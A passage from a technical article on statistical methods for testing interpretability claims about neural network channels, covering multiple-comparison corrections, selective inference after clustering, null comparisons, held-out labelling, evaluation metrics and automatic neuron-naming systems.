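The evidence for the second cause is only suggestive. It comes from comparing the similarities among a set's top sentences with the similarities between those sentences and their nearest neighbours. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between the two averaged 0.026 for sets with a pattern and 0.010 for sets without one. The difference is statistically clear, but both overlaps are very small.

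A few odd sentences also turned up repeatedly. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was among the top ten for 56 neurons, and the most unusual 1% of the Quora questions filled 48% of all the top-ten places. Removing these questions didn't eliminate the illusion. One could easily run the same check on images by counting how many channels' galleries contain each photograph.

BERT does have some consistent directions. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided each dataset into five bands, from a neuron's weakest responses to its strongest, and counted how often certain words appeared in each band. For about 1.6% of the neuron–word pairs, the word became steadily more common from the weakest band to the strongest in all four datasets, or steadily less common in all four. By chance, a word's frequency would rise or fall steadily across five bands 1.7% of the time in one dataset, but almost never in the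 same direction in all four. The test found stable meanings that the galleries did not show, because it used the whole range of responses and more than one dataset.

Researchers only partly know whether convolutional networks produce the same illusion. Bolukbasi and colleagues left images for future work. Szegedy and colleagues made a comparison with random directions but used no independent raters or random sets. When Gale and colleagues changed the dataset in their bus test, some of the "bus" labels failed. A full test would need blind annotators, all three kinds of set, and several photo collections that each contain the property.

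### 25,600 false matches

Suppose a researcher compares 512 channels with 1,000 labelled concepts and accepts any match with a p-value below 0.05. This means that a channel unrelated to the concept would match it that well less than 5% of the time. If none of the matches is real, the expected number of false ones is

$$512\times 1{,}000\times 0.05 = 25{,}600$$

or 50 names per channel. It doesn't matter for this average that some concepts, such as "dog" and "muzzle", tend to match the same channels.

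The best-known example of this mistake is from brain imaging. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recounts how researchers in 2009 put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and analysed the scan in the usual way. Parts of the salmon's brain appeared to respond to the people's emotions, because the analysis tested many small regions without correcting for how many there were.

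The simplest correction, named after Carlo Bonferroni, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here that gives 0.05/512,000, or about one in ten million, and the expected number of false matches falls from 25,600 to 0.05. This is strict enough to miss many real matches. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the share of reported matches that are false. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last position $i$ at which

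$$p_{(i)}\le \frac{i}{512{,}000}\times 0.05$$

and accepts every match up to that position. If it accepts 10,000 matches, roughly 500 of them at most should be false. (The guarantee is about the average over many such analyses, and it needs some conditions on how the tests depend on each other.)

Neither correction shows that a match is strong. With 50,000 dog photographs and 50,000 others, a difference in mean response of just 0.02 standard deviations has a p-value of about 0.002. A channel with that difference would be useless as a dog detector because its responses to the two groups would overlap almost completely.

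Testing many channels on few images can produce chance matches even when the researcher tests only one property. *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) re-examines a claim that 9.6% of the units in an object-recognition network were selective for the number of items in a picture. The original analysis used few pictures relative to the number of units, and the number-selective units disappeared when the sample was raised from 5 to 100 pictures per condition. With small samples, the same analysis also found such units in a network with random weights.

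That result is slightly odd, because an ordinary false-positive rate stays the same as the sample grows. The likely explanation is that a unit had to respond to the number of items and also show no effect of picture style. Units easily meet the second requirement in a small sample because the test is too weak to detect an effect of style.

### Two clusters from one bell curve

Clustering creates a different problem, which correcting for the number of tests cannot fix. If we draw 100 random numbers from a single bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the numbers contain no groups. K-means with $k=2$ would still split them, roughly at the median, into "cluster 1" and "cluster 2".

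The upper half of a bell curve has a mean of about 0.80 and the lower half −0.80, and each has a standard deviation of about 0.60. The usual statistic for comparing two means is the difference divided by its standard error:

$$t=\frac{0.80-(-0.80)}{0.60\sqrt{\tfrac1{50}+\tfrac1{50}}}\approx 13$$

A $t$ value of about 2 is normally enough for significance, and a $t$ value of 13 has a p-value far below $10^{-18}$. More data makes the error worse, since $t$ grows with the square root of the sample size. With 400 draws, $t$ would be about 26.

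The test gives the wrong answer because its p-value is valid only if the groups were fixed before anyone looked at the numbers. Gao, Bien and Witten (2020), in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, simulated 2,000 datasets of 100 points in two dimensions, with no real groups. They clustered each dataset and tested a randomly chosen pair of clusters. The p-values should have been spread evenly between 0 and 1, but they were far too small. Chen and Witten (2022), in *Selective inference for k-means clustering*, found the same for k-means.

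Forming the clusters on one half of the data and testing them on the other half doesn't solve the problem. If we use 50 of the draws to find the cut-off, which will be close to 0, we can only assign each of the other 50 to a cluster by checking whether it is above or below that cut-off. So all the new draws in the upper cluster are higher than all those in the lower one, by construction. The expected $t$ is still about 9, and it is lower than 13 only because there are fewer draws. Gao and colleagues also tried splitting the data, assigning each new point to a cluster by its three nearest neighbours in the first half, and the p-values were again far too small.

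They solve the problem by changing what the observed difference is compared with. Let $D$ be the distance between the two cluster means when there is no true difference, and $d$ the distance in the actual data. The ordinary p-value is the probability that $D\ge d$. Theirs counts only datasets that would have produced the same clusters:

$$p=\Pr\big(D\ge d\;\big|\;\text{the algorithm returns the same two clusters}\big)$$

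To compute the p-value, they move the two clusters closer together or further apart, keeping everything else about the data fixed, and work out at which distances the algorithm would still find the same clusters. In one of their examples, the actual distance was 4 and the algorithm found them at any distance of 2.8 or more. The p-value is then $\Pr(D\ge4)/\Pr(D\ge2.8)$. This is larger than $\Pr(D\ge4)$ because dividing by $\Pr(D\ge2.8)$ accounts for the separation that the algorithm guarantees.

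Chen and Witten extended the method to k-means by also requiring every intermediate step of the algorithm to come out the same. Chen and Gao (2023), in *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering*, adapted it to one measurement at a time, which is closer to testing whether two clusters of images differ in one channel's response. Using these tests on a convolutional layer would take care, because the theory in the first two papers assumes bell-shaped noise that is independent and equally large in every measurement, but channel responses are never negative and many of them rise and fall together.

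A simpler way to test the clusters for a property like "a dog is present" is to use labels that don't come from the responses. Suppose people label 100 new photographs without seeing what the channel did, and 40 of them contain dogs. The photographs are then split into the 50 with the highest responses and the 50 with the lowest. This split guarantees only a difference in response, so if the channel has nothing to do with dogs, each half should contain about 20 of the dog photographs. If one half contains 35 and the other 5, chance is not a believable explanation.

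Using new photographs guards against a name chosen to fit the old ones, and using an independent label avoids circular testing. Even a result of 35 and 5 doesn't show that the responses form two separate groups, because responses that increase smoothly from cats to dogs could give the same numbers.

### What each null comparison rules out

Four null comparisons are common in this kind of work, and each one removes a different explanation for a convincing result.

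| Comparison | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|
| Random images in place of the top images | The theme is common in the collection, or the observer sees themes everywhere |
| Random directions in place of the channel | Any direction in this layer would have had a coherent gallery |
| Shuffled labels | The best name won by luck because there were many candidates |
| An untrained network | The pattern comes from the photographs and the architecture, and training added nothing |

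Passing one comparison doesn't mean passing the others. BERT's neurons easily beat random sentences but not random directions.

The usual way to turn a null comparison into a p-value is to repeat it $B$ times and count how often the null score $T_b$ is at least as high as the real score $T$:

$$\hat p=\frac{1+\#\{b: T_b\ge T\}}{B+1}$$

Suppose a channel's best match among 1,000 concepts is "dog". The researcher shuffles the labels among the images 99 times, and each time finds the best match among all 1,000 concepts. If three of the shuffled runs produce a match at least as good as the real one, the p-value is (3 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.04. Because every run repeats the whole search, this p-value accounts for the number of concepts tried. If the researcher also picked this channel as the best of 512, the search in each shuffled run has to cover all 512 channels too.

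When the labels are outlines of objects, a shuffle test should move whole outlines from one image to another. Scattering the labelled pixels would destroy the objects' shapes and positions as well as the link between labels and images, so almost any channel that responds to a compact area in the middle of a picture would score above the null distribution.

None of the four comparisons can reliably distinguish a property from another that usually appears with it. If most of the dogs in a collection are standing on grass, a channel that responds to grass can pass all four, and the researcher will mistakenly name it "dog".

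### Untrained networks

An untrained network has random weights, but similar photographs still tend to give similar responses. This probably explains why Klindt and colleagues' k-means directions scored better than channels even before training.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. A separate language model generated a description of what each autoencoder direction responded to, then classified marked words in texts by whether they fitted the description. The score is the probability that a correct example gets a higher rating than an incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5.

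For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. In another control, Heap and colleagues kept the trained weights but replaced the list of numbers for each word with new random noise every time the word appeared. Scores then fell almost to chance. So the descriptions depend on some consistent structure in the input, but we can't tell from the score whether the network has learned anything from it.

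In the random networks, most directions responded to only one word or a few. In the trained network, directions responded to a wider range of words in later layers, as expected if those layers represent more abstract properties. The score didn't reflect this difference because "responds to the word 'dog'" is an easy description to verify. An image network could have the same problem. If a direction responded to green, people would agree on that description and predict the responses well, even if the weights were random.

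The overlap has exceptions. Random versions of the smaller models scored relatively poorly, and Heap and colleagues cite work on chess in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. They claim only that a high average score isn't enough to show that an autoencoder has found something the model learned.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, released in December 2025 and since revised, makes a broader argument of this kind. It is a position paper that treats every explanation of a network as a statistical estimate, with four ways to go wrong. The examples in the last column apply them to a dog channel:

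| Failure | Meaning | "This channel encodes dogs" |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result depends on the sample, the random seed or the settings, or ignores multiple comparisons | Another 60 pictures would have suggested "wolf" |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly | "Dog" is the best of 1,000 names, with an IoU of 0.05 |
| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations fit equally well | "Dog" and "pet" fit all the test pictures equally well |
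| Mismatch between measurement and claim | The study measures something other than what it claims | A probe can read "dog" from the layer, so the network must use it |

Non-identifiability is the most serious of the four failures, according to the paper. More data of the same kind doesn't help with it. If every pet in the collection is a dog, a million more photographs from the same source won't separate the names "pet" and "dog". Null comparisons help mostly with the fourth failure, which is the subject of the paper's experiments.

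Those experiments used linear probes on language models and compared each model with 100 randomised copies. Probes for whether a film review was positive did much better than guessing at every layer of BERT, but they did not differ significantly from probes on the random copies at any layer. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only probes on BERT's middle layers did significantly better than those on the random copies.

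The third experiment used a small Pythia model to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The lists of numbers that represent the words explained about 45% of the variation before they entered the first layer. After they passed through randomised layers, this fell to about 38%. The trained layers kept slightly more than the random ones, and the difference was statistically clear by the last layers. The gap between the trained and random versions therefore shows what the network has learned, and it is much smaller than the gap between the trained version and guessing.

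A claim that training taught a layer to represent dogs needs a comparison with an untrained network. The weaker claim that a dog's presence can be decoded from the layer's activations can still be true if decoding also works with random weights, but it is then much less interesting.

### The Polysemanticity Index

Gupta and Kumar built null comparisons into a score for single channels (*Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, 2025). The score is meant to be high if a channel's strongest responses fall into separate groups that people can name. They applied it to the last two blocks of layers in a ResNet-50, using photographs from Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 categories.

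For each channel, they cut out the 50 image patches with the highest responses, turned them into vectors with CLIP and ran k-means with two to five clusters. Three scores describe the result. The first, $S$, is the average silhouette, which for a single patch is

$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

where $a$ is the mean distance to the other patches in its own cluster and $b$ is the mean distance to the patches in the nearest other cluster. They kept the number of clusters with the highest average. The second score, $Q$, measures how well the clusters line up with the ImageNet categories. The third, $D$, uses CLIP to compare each cluster's average vector with 1,602 short text descriptions, and takes the gap between the best match and the second best.

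Each score then needs a null comparison, because it can be high when there are no groups. For the evenly spaced points 1, 2, 3 and 4, the clusters {1, 2} and {3, 4} have an average silhouette of 0.47. Gupta and Kumar therefore subtract the mean of 20 null runs, $\mu$, divide by their standard deviation, $\sigma$, and squeeze the result into the range from 0 to 1:

$$\hat S=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(S-\mu_S)/\sigma_S}},\qquad \mathrm{PSI}=\hat S\cdot\hat Q\cdot\hat D$$

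A channel at chance level on all three gets 0.5³ = 0.125.

The null for $S$ can't work as the paper describes it. Each null run applies one random rotation $R$ to all 50 vectors together. But a rotation doesn't change the distance between any two points:

$$\lVert Rz_i-Rz_j\rVert=\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert$$

It doesn't change the angles either. The silhouette depends only on distances, so every null run has the same best clustering and score as the real data. Apart from rounding errors and the random starting points of k-means, $S-\mu_S$ is 0 and $\hat S$ is 0.5 for every channel, whether its patches form two tight groups or none. The index would then be half of $\hat Q\cdot\hat D$.

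This doesn't fit the results. Gupta and Kumar report how often a real channel scores higher than a null one, where 0.5 would be chance:

| Score | Last block | Block before it |
|---|---|---|
| $\hat S$ alone | 1.000 | 0.960 |
| $\hat Q$ alone | 0.934 | 0.890 |
| $\hat D$ alone | 0.874 | 0.820 |
| Full index | 0.987 | 0.940 |

At one point the text gives 0.599 instead of 0.987 for the full index in the last block, which is probably a slip. A shared rotation should not produce a perfect 1.000 for $\hat S$, so the code may not match the description. Rotating each vector separately, for example, would scatter the points in all directions. That null would be too easy to beat, because almost any set of real photographs would look clustered by comparison.

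The other two scores also have problems. The null for $Q$ shuffles the cluster assignments, which tests whether CLIP's clusters match ImageNet's categories. They usually will if several patches come from the same category, whichever channel selected them. The formula for $D$ doesn't compare the clusters' names with each other, so two clusters that both clearly match "dog" would get a high score, even though the channel would then seem to have only one meaning.

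The index was higher in the last block than in the one before it, and Gupta and Kumar conclude that channels become more polysemantic with depth. Patch size could explain some of this increase. They matched the size of each patch to the receptive field, which near the end of a ResNet-50 is wider than the photograph. CLIP learned from whole captioned photographs, so it may be better at grouping and naming the larger patches.

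The ranking of channels also isn't very stable. Using the top 40 patches instead of the top 50 gave a ranking that correlated only 0.42 with the original. Replacing CLIP's text encoder gave a correlation of 0.21 for $D$.

The paper's causal test swapped patches in 10 channels from the last block, all with high scores. For each channel, Gupta and Kumar replaced the patch of an image with the strongest response and measured the change at that position:

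| Replacement | Change in response |
|---|---|
| A patch from the same cluster | +0.15 on average, relative to the channel's usual range |
| A patch from the channel's other cluster | Clear decrease |
| A patch from an unrelated channel | Clear decrease |
| A patch from the same cluster, pasted elsewhere in the image | About zero |

They take this as evidence that the clusters are what activates the channel. The first and third rows suggest that the content of the patch matters, but the second row is hard to reconcile with the main claim. If a channel responds strongly to both dog faces and poles, replacing a dog face with a pole should leave the response high, since both patches were among the channel's top 50. One possible explanation is that a pole pasted into a picture of a dog clashes with its surroundings, which also affect the response. In that case, patches from the same cluster may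 do better partly because they blend in. Without results for channels with low scores, the experiment also can't show that the index picks out the right channels.

A valid null for $S$ would keep everything about the patches except the separate groups. One option is to draw 50 points from a single bell-shaped cloud with the same centre and the same spread in each direction as the real vectors, and cluster them with the same free choice of two to five groups. Only channels whose patches separate more cleanly than these artificial points would count as having several groups. A channel that responds to dogs in general might still split into dogs facing left and dogs facing right, but its silhouette would be no higher than for two halves of a single cloud. For $Q$, $D$ and the comparison between blocks, the null should use random patches of the same size from the same photographs, which keeps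 CLIP's contribution and removes the channel's.

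## Testing a named property on held-out images

A channel that responds to furry muzzles can be wrongly named "dog" even if it outperforms every null comparison. Testing the name requires new images, labels from people who haven't seen the channel's responses, and at least one competing description.

### The procedure

1. Write the property down so that other people can apply it. "Dog" leaves too much open. A usable version is "part of a real dog is visible; any breed counts, but wolves, foxes, toys and drawings don't". If two people try this on 100 images and often disagree, the wording needs work.
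2. Decide how to turn the feature map into one number, which threshold to use and which score to report. The threshold should be a fixed response, such as 20, taken from the images that suggested the name. "The top 1% of the new images" won't do, because some images are in the top 1% even in a collection without dogs.
3. Draw fresh images from the channel's whole range, including images with a weak response or none.
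4. Shuffle the images and have people label them without seeing the responses. Someone who knows that an image got a high response will look harder for a dog in the background.
5. Label the same images for the rival descriptions, and compare the scores.

### Nine hundred flagged images

In a hypothetical test on 10,000 held-out images, people find dogs in 1,200. The channel flags 900 images, and 720 of those have dogs.

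| | Dog | No dog | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 720 | 180 | 900 |
| Not flagged | 480 | 8,620 | 9,100 |
| Total | 1,200 | 8,800 | 10,000 |

$$\text{precision}=\frac{720}{900}=0.80\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{720}{1{,}200}=0.60$$

Two common scores combine these. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is pulled towards the lower of the two, and IoU is the measure from Network Dissection applied to whole images:

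$$F_1=\frac{2\times0.80\times0.60}{0.80+0.60}=0.69\qquad \text{IoU}=\frac{720}{720+180+480}=0.52$$

There is no need to report both, because $F_1 = 2\,\text{IoU}/(1+\text{IoU})$ and they always rank descriptions in the same order.

If the channel had nothing to do with dogs, about 108 of its 900 flagged images would show one, so 720 is a strong result. But it misses two dogs in five. Splitting the images by response shows where the name stops fitting:

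| Rank by response | Images | With dogs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 100 | 99 | 99% |
| 101–900 | 800 | 621 | 78% |
| 901–2,000 | 1,100 | 330 | 30% |
| 2,001–5,000 | 3,000 | 100 | 3% |
| 5,001–10,000 | 5,000 | 50 | 1% |

A gallery of top-activating images would include only images from the first row of the table. Lowering the threshold to flag 2,000 images would raise recall to 0.88 and cut precision to 0.53, which may be better for some purposes. Anyone who picks the threshold after seeing this table needs another set of images to compute the score.

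### Dogs or furry muzzles

Suppose that many of the 180 false alarms turn out to be foxes facing the camera, and that many of the missed dogs are facing away. This suggests a rival description, "a furry muzzle is visible". Since the idea came from the test images, it needs a new set too. For simplicity, let the new set have the same totals as the old one:

| | Images | Flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
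| Dog, muzzle visible | 800 | 700 | 88% |
| Dog, no muzzle visible | 400 | 20 | 5% |
| No dog, but a furry muzzle | 200 | 160 | 80% |
| Neither | 8,600 | 20 | 0.2% |

"Dog" scores the same as before. "Furry muzzle visible" has a precision of 860/900 = 0.96, a recall of 860/1,000 = 0.86 and an IoU of 0.83. The two descriptions give different labels only for the images in the two middle rows, so those images determine which description fits the channel better. "Furry muzzle visible" does, because the channel flags 80% of the foxes and other furry animals but only 5% of the dogs with no muzzle showing.

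If a collection had no foxes and nearly every dog in it faced the camera, the two descriptions would score almost the same, however many images it held. It can then help to collect, say, 200 images of dogs seen from behind and 200 of foxes facing the camera, and report the share flagged in each group. These images shouldn't count towards the overall precision, because the experimenter chose the proportion of foxes.

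"Furry muzzle" fits the four rows better than "dog" does, but it may still be wrong. "Two dark eyes above a dark nose" would also fit those rows, and telling the two descriptions apart would require other images, such as dogs with their eyes hidden.

Some rival explanations of a channel's response involve something missing from the picture. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) show that a channel can respond to one pattern only when another is absent, by giving the first a positive weight and the second a negative one. For example, a network's evidence for "Irish setter" can include the absence of other breeds' snouts.

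A channel might add the response of a muzzle channel and subtract that of a cat-face channel. A dog alone might then give 5, a dog with a cat 0, and a cat alone −5. The images with the highest responses would contain no cats, so someone looking only at those images would not learn that cats lower the response. Testing "muzzle and no cat" requires photographs of dogs with cats. It also helps to record the sum before the threshold at zero, because afterwards a cat alone gives 0, the same as an empty street. Hesse and colleagues recommend searching for the inputs with the lowest values before the threshold, as well as those with the highest.

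### Grass, people and a second collection

Suppose a channel responds only to grass, and 960 of the 1,200 dogs in the collection are on grass. Another 240 images show grass without a dog. The channel flags all 1,200 grassy images, so its precision and recall for "dog" are both 0.80, which is better than the channel in the worked example. Testing on new images from the same source won't reveal that the channel detects grass rather than dogs, because dogs will be on grass just as often in those images.

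A second collection, photographed inside people's homes, might have 1,000 dogs, with only 50 on grass. The channel's recall for "dog" would then fall from 0.80 to 0.05. People are a similar problem, because many photographs of dogs also show someone holding the lead. A collection of photographs of stray dogs would be a useful check.

Recall and the false-alarm rate are the figures to compare between collections, with the same threshold used in both. Precision is less suitable because it also depends on how common dogs are in each collection, as in Gale and colleagues' tests.

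A drop in recall could have other causes, such as darker or blurrier photographs. Comparing dogs on grass with dogs on carpet within each collection helps separate these causes from the effect of grass. If the response is weak for both, grass doesn't explain the drop.

### Which score to report

Researchers have scored descriptions in many ways, often without explaining their choice. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen and colleagues fit the evaluations from 19 studies into one framework, NeuronEval. Each evaluation compares a list of the channel's responses with a list of whether the property is present, with one entry per image, pixel or word. The evaluations differ in the images they use, the source of the labels, how finely they divide the input, and the formula that compares the lists.

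They then put 18 formulas through two checks, based on the idea that a correct description should score higher than one that is too narrow or too broad:

- In the Missing Labels Test, they remove a random half of the "yes" labels. This imitates a description that is too narrow, such as "black cat" for a channel that responds to all cats.
- In the Extra Labels Test, they give random other images a "yes" label until there are twice as many. This imitates a description that is too broad, such as "animal" for a channel that responds to dogs.

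A usable score should fall both times. In the worked example, the expected results are:

| Labels | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | F1 | IoU | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| Half removed | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| Doubled | 0.83 | 0.31 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.43 |

Removing the label from half of the dog images doesn't change recall, because the channel still flags 60% of those that keep it. It also hardly changes accuracy, the share of images on which the channel and the label match. Adding the label to 1,200 random images raises precision slightly, because the channel already flags a few of them.

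Oikarinen and colleagues ran both tests on vision and language models, including hidden units, output units and linear probes, and on simulated units that matched a property perfectly. A formula passed if its score fell by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of units in every version of the tests. Some of the results for real units are below, with their "precision" and "recall" swapped to match the usage here:

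| Formula | Fell with half the labels removed | Fell with labels doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 99% of units | 0% |
| Recall | 46% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% |
| AUC | 53% | 99.99% |
| Difference in mean response | 60% | 99% |
| F1 | 94% | 99.8% |
| IoU | 94% | 99.8% |
| Correlation | 99% | 99.9% |

AUC is the chance that a random image with the property gets a higher response than a random image without it. Only F1, IoU, correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision–recall curve passed every test, and two other metrics were borderline.

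Most of the failures occur because the property is rare. Suppose a channel matches a property perfectly and a share $\gamma$ of the images have the property. Removing half the labels lowers accuracy by $\gamma/2$. If one image in ten has the property, accuracy drops by a clear 0.05, but if one in 1,000 does, it drops by only 0.0005 and fails the test. IoU falls from 1 to 0.5 in both cases, because it doesn't count images that have neither the property nor a strong response. When more than 10% of images had the property, every formula except precision passed the Extra Labels Test.

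Even a good formula can give misleading scores if the images are poorly chosen. Some researchers compute the correlation on a mix of the images with the highest responses and a random sample. Oikarinen and colleagues tested this with 25 images of each kind, and the correlation fell for only 60% of units in the Extra Labels Test. The top images make up half the sample, so the result is close to precision.

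Passing is only a minimum requirement, so they also compared the formulas more directly, using units whose correct name is known, mostly in the output layer. They measured how reliably each formula scored correct names above incorrect ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation scored highest at 0.88, followed by cosine similarity at 0.87. F1 and IoU scored 0.81, probably because applying a threshold discards information. One drawback of cosine similarity is that it changes when a constant is added to all of a channel's responses. This ranking is less certain than the failures because hidden channels may differ from output units.

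Correlation over the full range is a good main score for a claim about a detector. Precision and recall are also worth reporting, because they show whether the description is too broad or too narrow.

### Labelling fewer images

Having people label every image is expensive. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, estimate that testing one description of one channel would cost about $600 if three raters labeled each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. A small random sample would cost less, but it may contain no examples of a rare property. If one image in 1,000 has the property, a random sample of 90 images will include none that have it 91% of the time.

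Importance sampling picks informative images more often and then corrects for having done so. A simple version for the worked example is to label 300 flagged images and 300 others. About 240 of the flagged images will have dogs, and about 16 of the others. Taken at face value, that is a recall of 240/256 = 0.94. But each flagged image stands for 900/300 = 3 images in the collection, and each of the others for 9,100/300 = 30.3:

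$$\text{recall}\approx\frac{240\times3}{240\times3+16\times30.3}=0.60$$

The corrected recall is unbiased but still uncertain. Finding 12 or 20 dogs among the unflagged images instead of 16 would be quite normal, and would give a recall of 0.66 or 0.54. Labeling more of the unflagged images that are likely to contain dogs would reduce this uncertainty most.

Oikarinen and colleagues use this idea to estimate the correlation. Write $\tilde a_i$ for the channel's response to image $i$ and $\tilde c_i$ for the label, each with its mean subtracted and divided by its standard deviation. The correlation is the average of $\tilde a_i\tilde c_i$ over all $N$ images. If the sample $S$ has $n$ images, and $q_i$ is the probability of picking image $i$ at each draw, the estimate is

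$$\rho\approx\frac1n\sum_{i\in S}\frac{1/N}{q_i}\,\tilde a_i\,\tilde c_i$$

The estimate varies least when $q_i$ is proportional to the size of $\tilde a_i\tilde c_i$, so the best images to label are those that affect the correlation most. The true labels aren't known in advance, so SigLIP, a model trained on captioned images, predicts them. Poor predictions make the estimate less precise but don't bias the weighting, provided every image has some chance of selection.

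This sampling method reached the same error as uniform sampling with roughly a thirtieth of the labels, both in a simulation with ImageNet's own labels and in a trial with paid raters. The trial covered only five channels, chosen because they had clear names such as "lizard", so the reduction in labels might be smaller for vaguer descriptions. Sampling by the channel's response alone, without SigLIP, also beat uniform sampling by a wide margin.

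Raters made mistakes on 13% of the images. This is a serious problem for rare properties. If ten images out of 10,000 have the property, one rater would correctly mark about nine of them and wrongly mark about 1,300 others. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore combine the answers with Bayes' rule, starting from a prior probability that the property is present. If the prior is 1% and two raters say yes, the probability is

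$$\frac{0.87^2\times0.01}{0.87^2\times0.01+0.13^2\times0.99}\approx0.31$$

so even two yes answers leave it more likely that the property is absent. If SigLIP's estimate gives a prior of 50%, the same two answers give 98%. Using SigLIP for the prior cut the number of ratings needed by another factor of about five. Together, the two savings reduced the estimated cost of testing 1,000 descriptions from $108,000 to $720, with 90 images per description and two raters per image.

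The drawback of the second saving is that the labels no longer come only from people. If SigLIP tends to give images with grass a high probability of containing a dog, its prior will bias the labels the same way. Also reporting the result with a fixed prior, as in the main study, shows how much the result depends on SigLIP.

### How far the score can be off

A description's score on the test images will differ somewhat from its score on all the images the same source could supply. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, bound this difference, called the generalisation gap, by treating the search for a name as machine learning in reverse. The search is for a label that fits a given channel instead of a network that fits a given label, and both kinds of search can overfit.

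For several scores, the gap is below the following margin for all candidate descriptions at once, with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|C|/\delta)}{2m}}$$

Here $|C|$ is the number of candidates and $m$ is the number of images that count towards the score. For recall, only images with the property count, and for IoU, only those that have the property or a strong response. With $\delta=0.05$, the worked example gives:

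| Score | $m$ | Margin, one description fixed in advance | Margin, best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 10,000 | 0.014 | 0.023 |
| Precision | 900 | 0.045 | 0.077 |
| Recall | 1,200 | 0.039 | 0.066 |
| IoU | 1,380 | 0.037 | 0.062 |

Searching through 1,000 names therefore widens the margin only modestly, because $|C|$ is inside a logarithm. The rarity of the property matters more. With ten dogs in the test set instead of 1,200, the margin for recall would be 0.43 even for a single description, which is too wide to be useful.

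In simulations by Yan and colleagues, the error shrank with the square root of the number of images, as the formula predicts. For a property found in one image in 1,000, recall and AUC had much larger errors than IoU and precision. Accuracy had the smallest error throughout, but this isn't a reason to use it. When a property is rare, nearly all the images are easy negatives, which makes accuracy stable but also made it fail the sanity checks.

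The bound assumes that the test images are drawn independently from the source the claim is about. It can hold even if most dogs in that source are on grass, so it doesn't rule out that the feature map encodes grass rather than dogs.

A small gap also doesn't mean that the same name will score highest every time, since "dog" and "wolf" may have nearly equal scores. Yan and colleagues use the bootstrap to measure how much the top name varies. They draw a new set of the same size from the original images, with replacement, so some images appear more than once and others not at all. They run the naming method on this set, repeat the process 100 times and count how often each name scores highest. If "dog" scores highest 70 times, "wolf" 15, "fur" 11 and "muzzle" 4, the most common names that together account for at least 95 runs are "dog", "wolf" and "fur", and reporting all three reflects the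 uncertainty better than reporting "dog" alone.

They tried this with Network Dissection and with CLIP-Dissect, which picks names using CLIP:

| | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-Base |
|---|---|---|
| Runs won by the most common name, Network Dissection | 79% | 28% |
| Runs won by the most common name, CLIP-Dissect | 67% | 54% |
| Names needed to cover 90% of runs, Network Dissection | 2.1 | 7.0 |
| Names needed to cover 90% of runs, CLIP-Dissect | 3.1 | 5.6 |

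Both networks are convolutional, and the figures are averages over channels. In ConvNeXt-Base, a single name from Network Dissection is evidently unreliable, because a slightly different sample of the same images would usually have produced a different name.

Yan and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the chance that the set contains the right name, but the bound is hard to use. It assumes that the right name is among the candidates and beats every other one by a known margin, which is roughly what the researcher wants to find out. The proof also seems to assume that the 100 runs are independent, although they all resample the same original images. If those images include no wolves, none of the runs will either. The sets are still useful for choosing competing names to test, such as "dog", "wolf" and "fur".

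### Names from automatic systems

A layer can have thousands of channels, so researchers have built systems that propose names for them. Network Dissection was an early one. MILAN uses a captioning model trained on people's descriptions of channels. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) introduces another system and compares it with these two. The paper finds that MILAN is sometimes very accurate but often too generic or wrong, and that Network Dissection fails when the right concept isn't in its dataset. It also reports that not every channel has a clear concept. A system that always returns a name will therefore give some channels names that don't fit them well.

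The crowdsourced study by Oikarinen and colleagues is the best check of these systems, because people labelled images from the full range of responses. It covered 100 random channels from the last block of a ResNet-50 and the same number of units from a transformer. The table gives the average correlation between the ResNet-50 channels and the proposed property, with each choice of prior:

| System | How it finds a name | Fixed prior | SigLIP prior |
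|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations, limited to one concept | Fits SigLIP's labels to the full range of responses | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| CLIP-Dissect | Matches strong responses to a list of words, using CLIP | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | A language model summarises captions of top images | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| INVERT | Picks the label with the highest AUC | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| MAIA | A language model runs its own experiments on the channel | 0.12 | 0.13 |

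Linear Explanations also came first on the transformer. Its names, the choice of test images and one of the priors all drew on SigLIP, which might have favoured the method, but it also came first with the fixed prior. Oikarinen and colleagues think it did well because it is the only one of the five methods designed to fit the whole range of responses. The systems based on language models often produced overly specific descriptions that fitted only the strongest responses.

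Even at the best average, 0.21, the proposed property accounts for only about 4% of the variation in a typical channel's response. Rater errors lower this figure, and some channels did much better than average. Even so, an automatic name is only a hypothesis about what a channel encodes.

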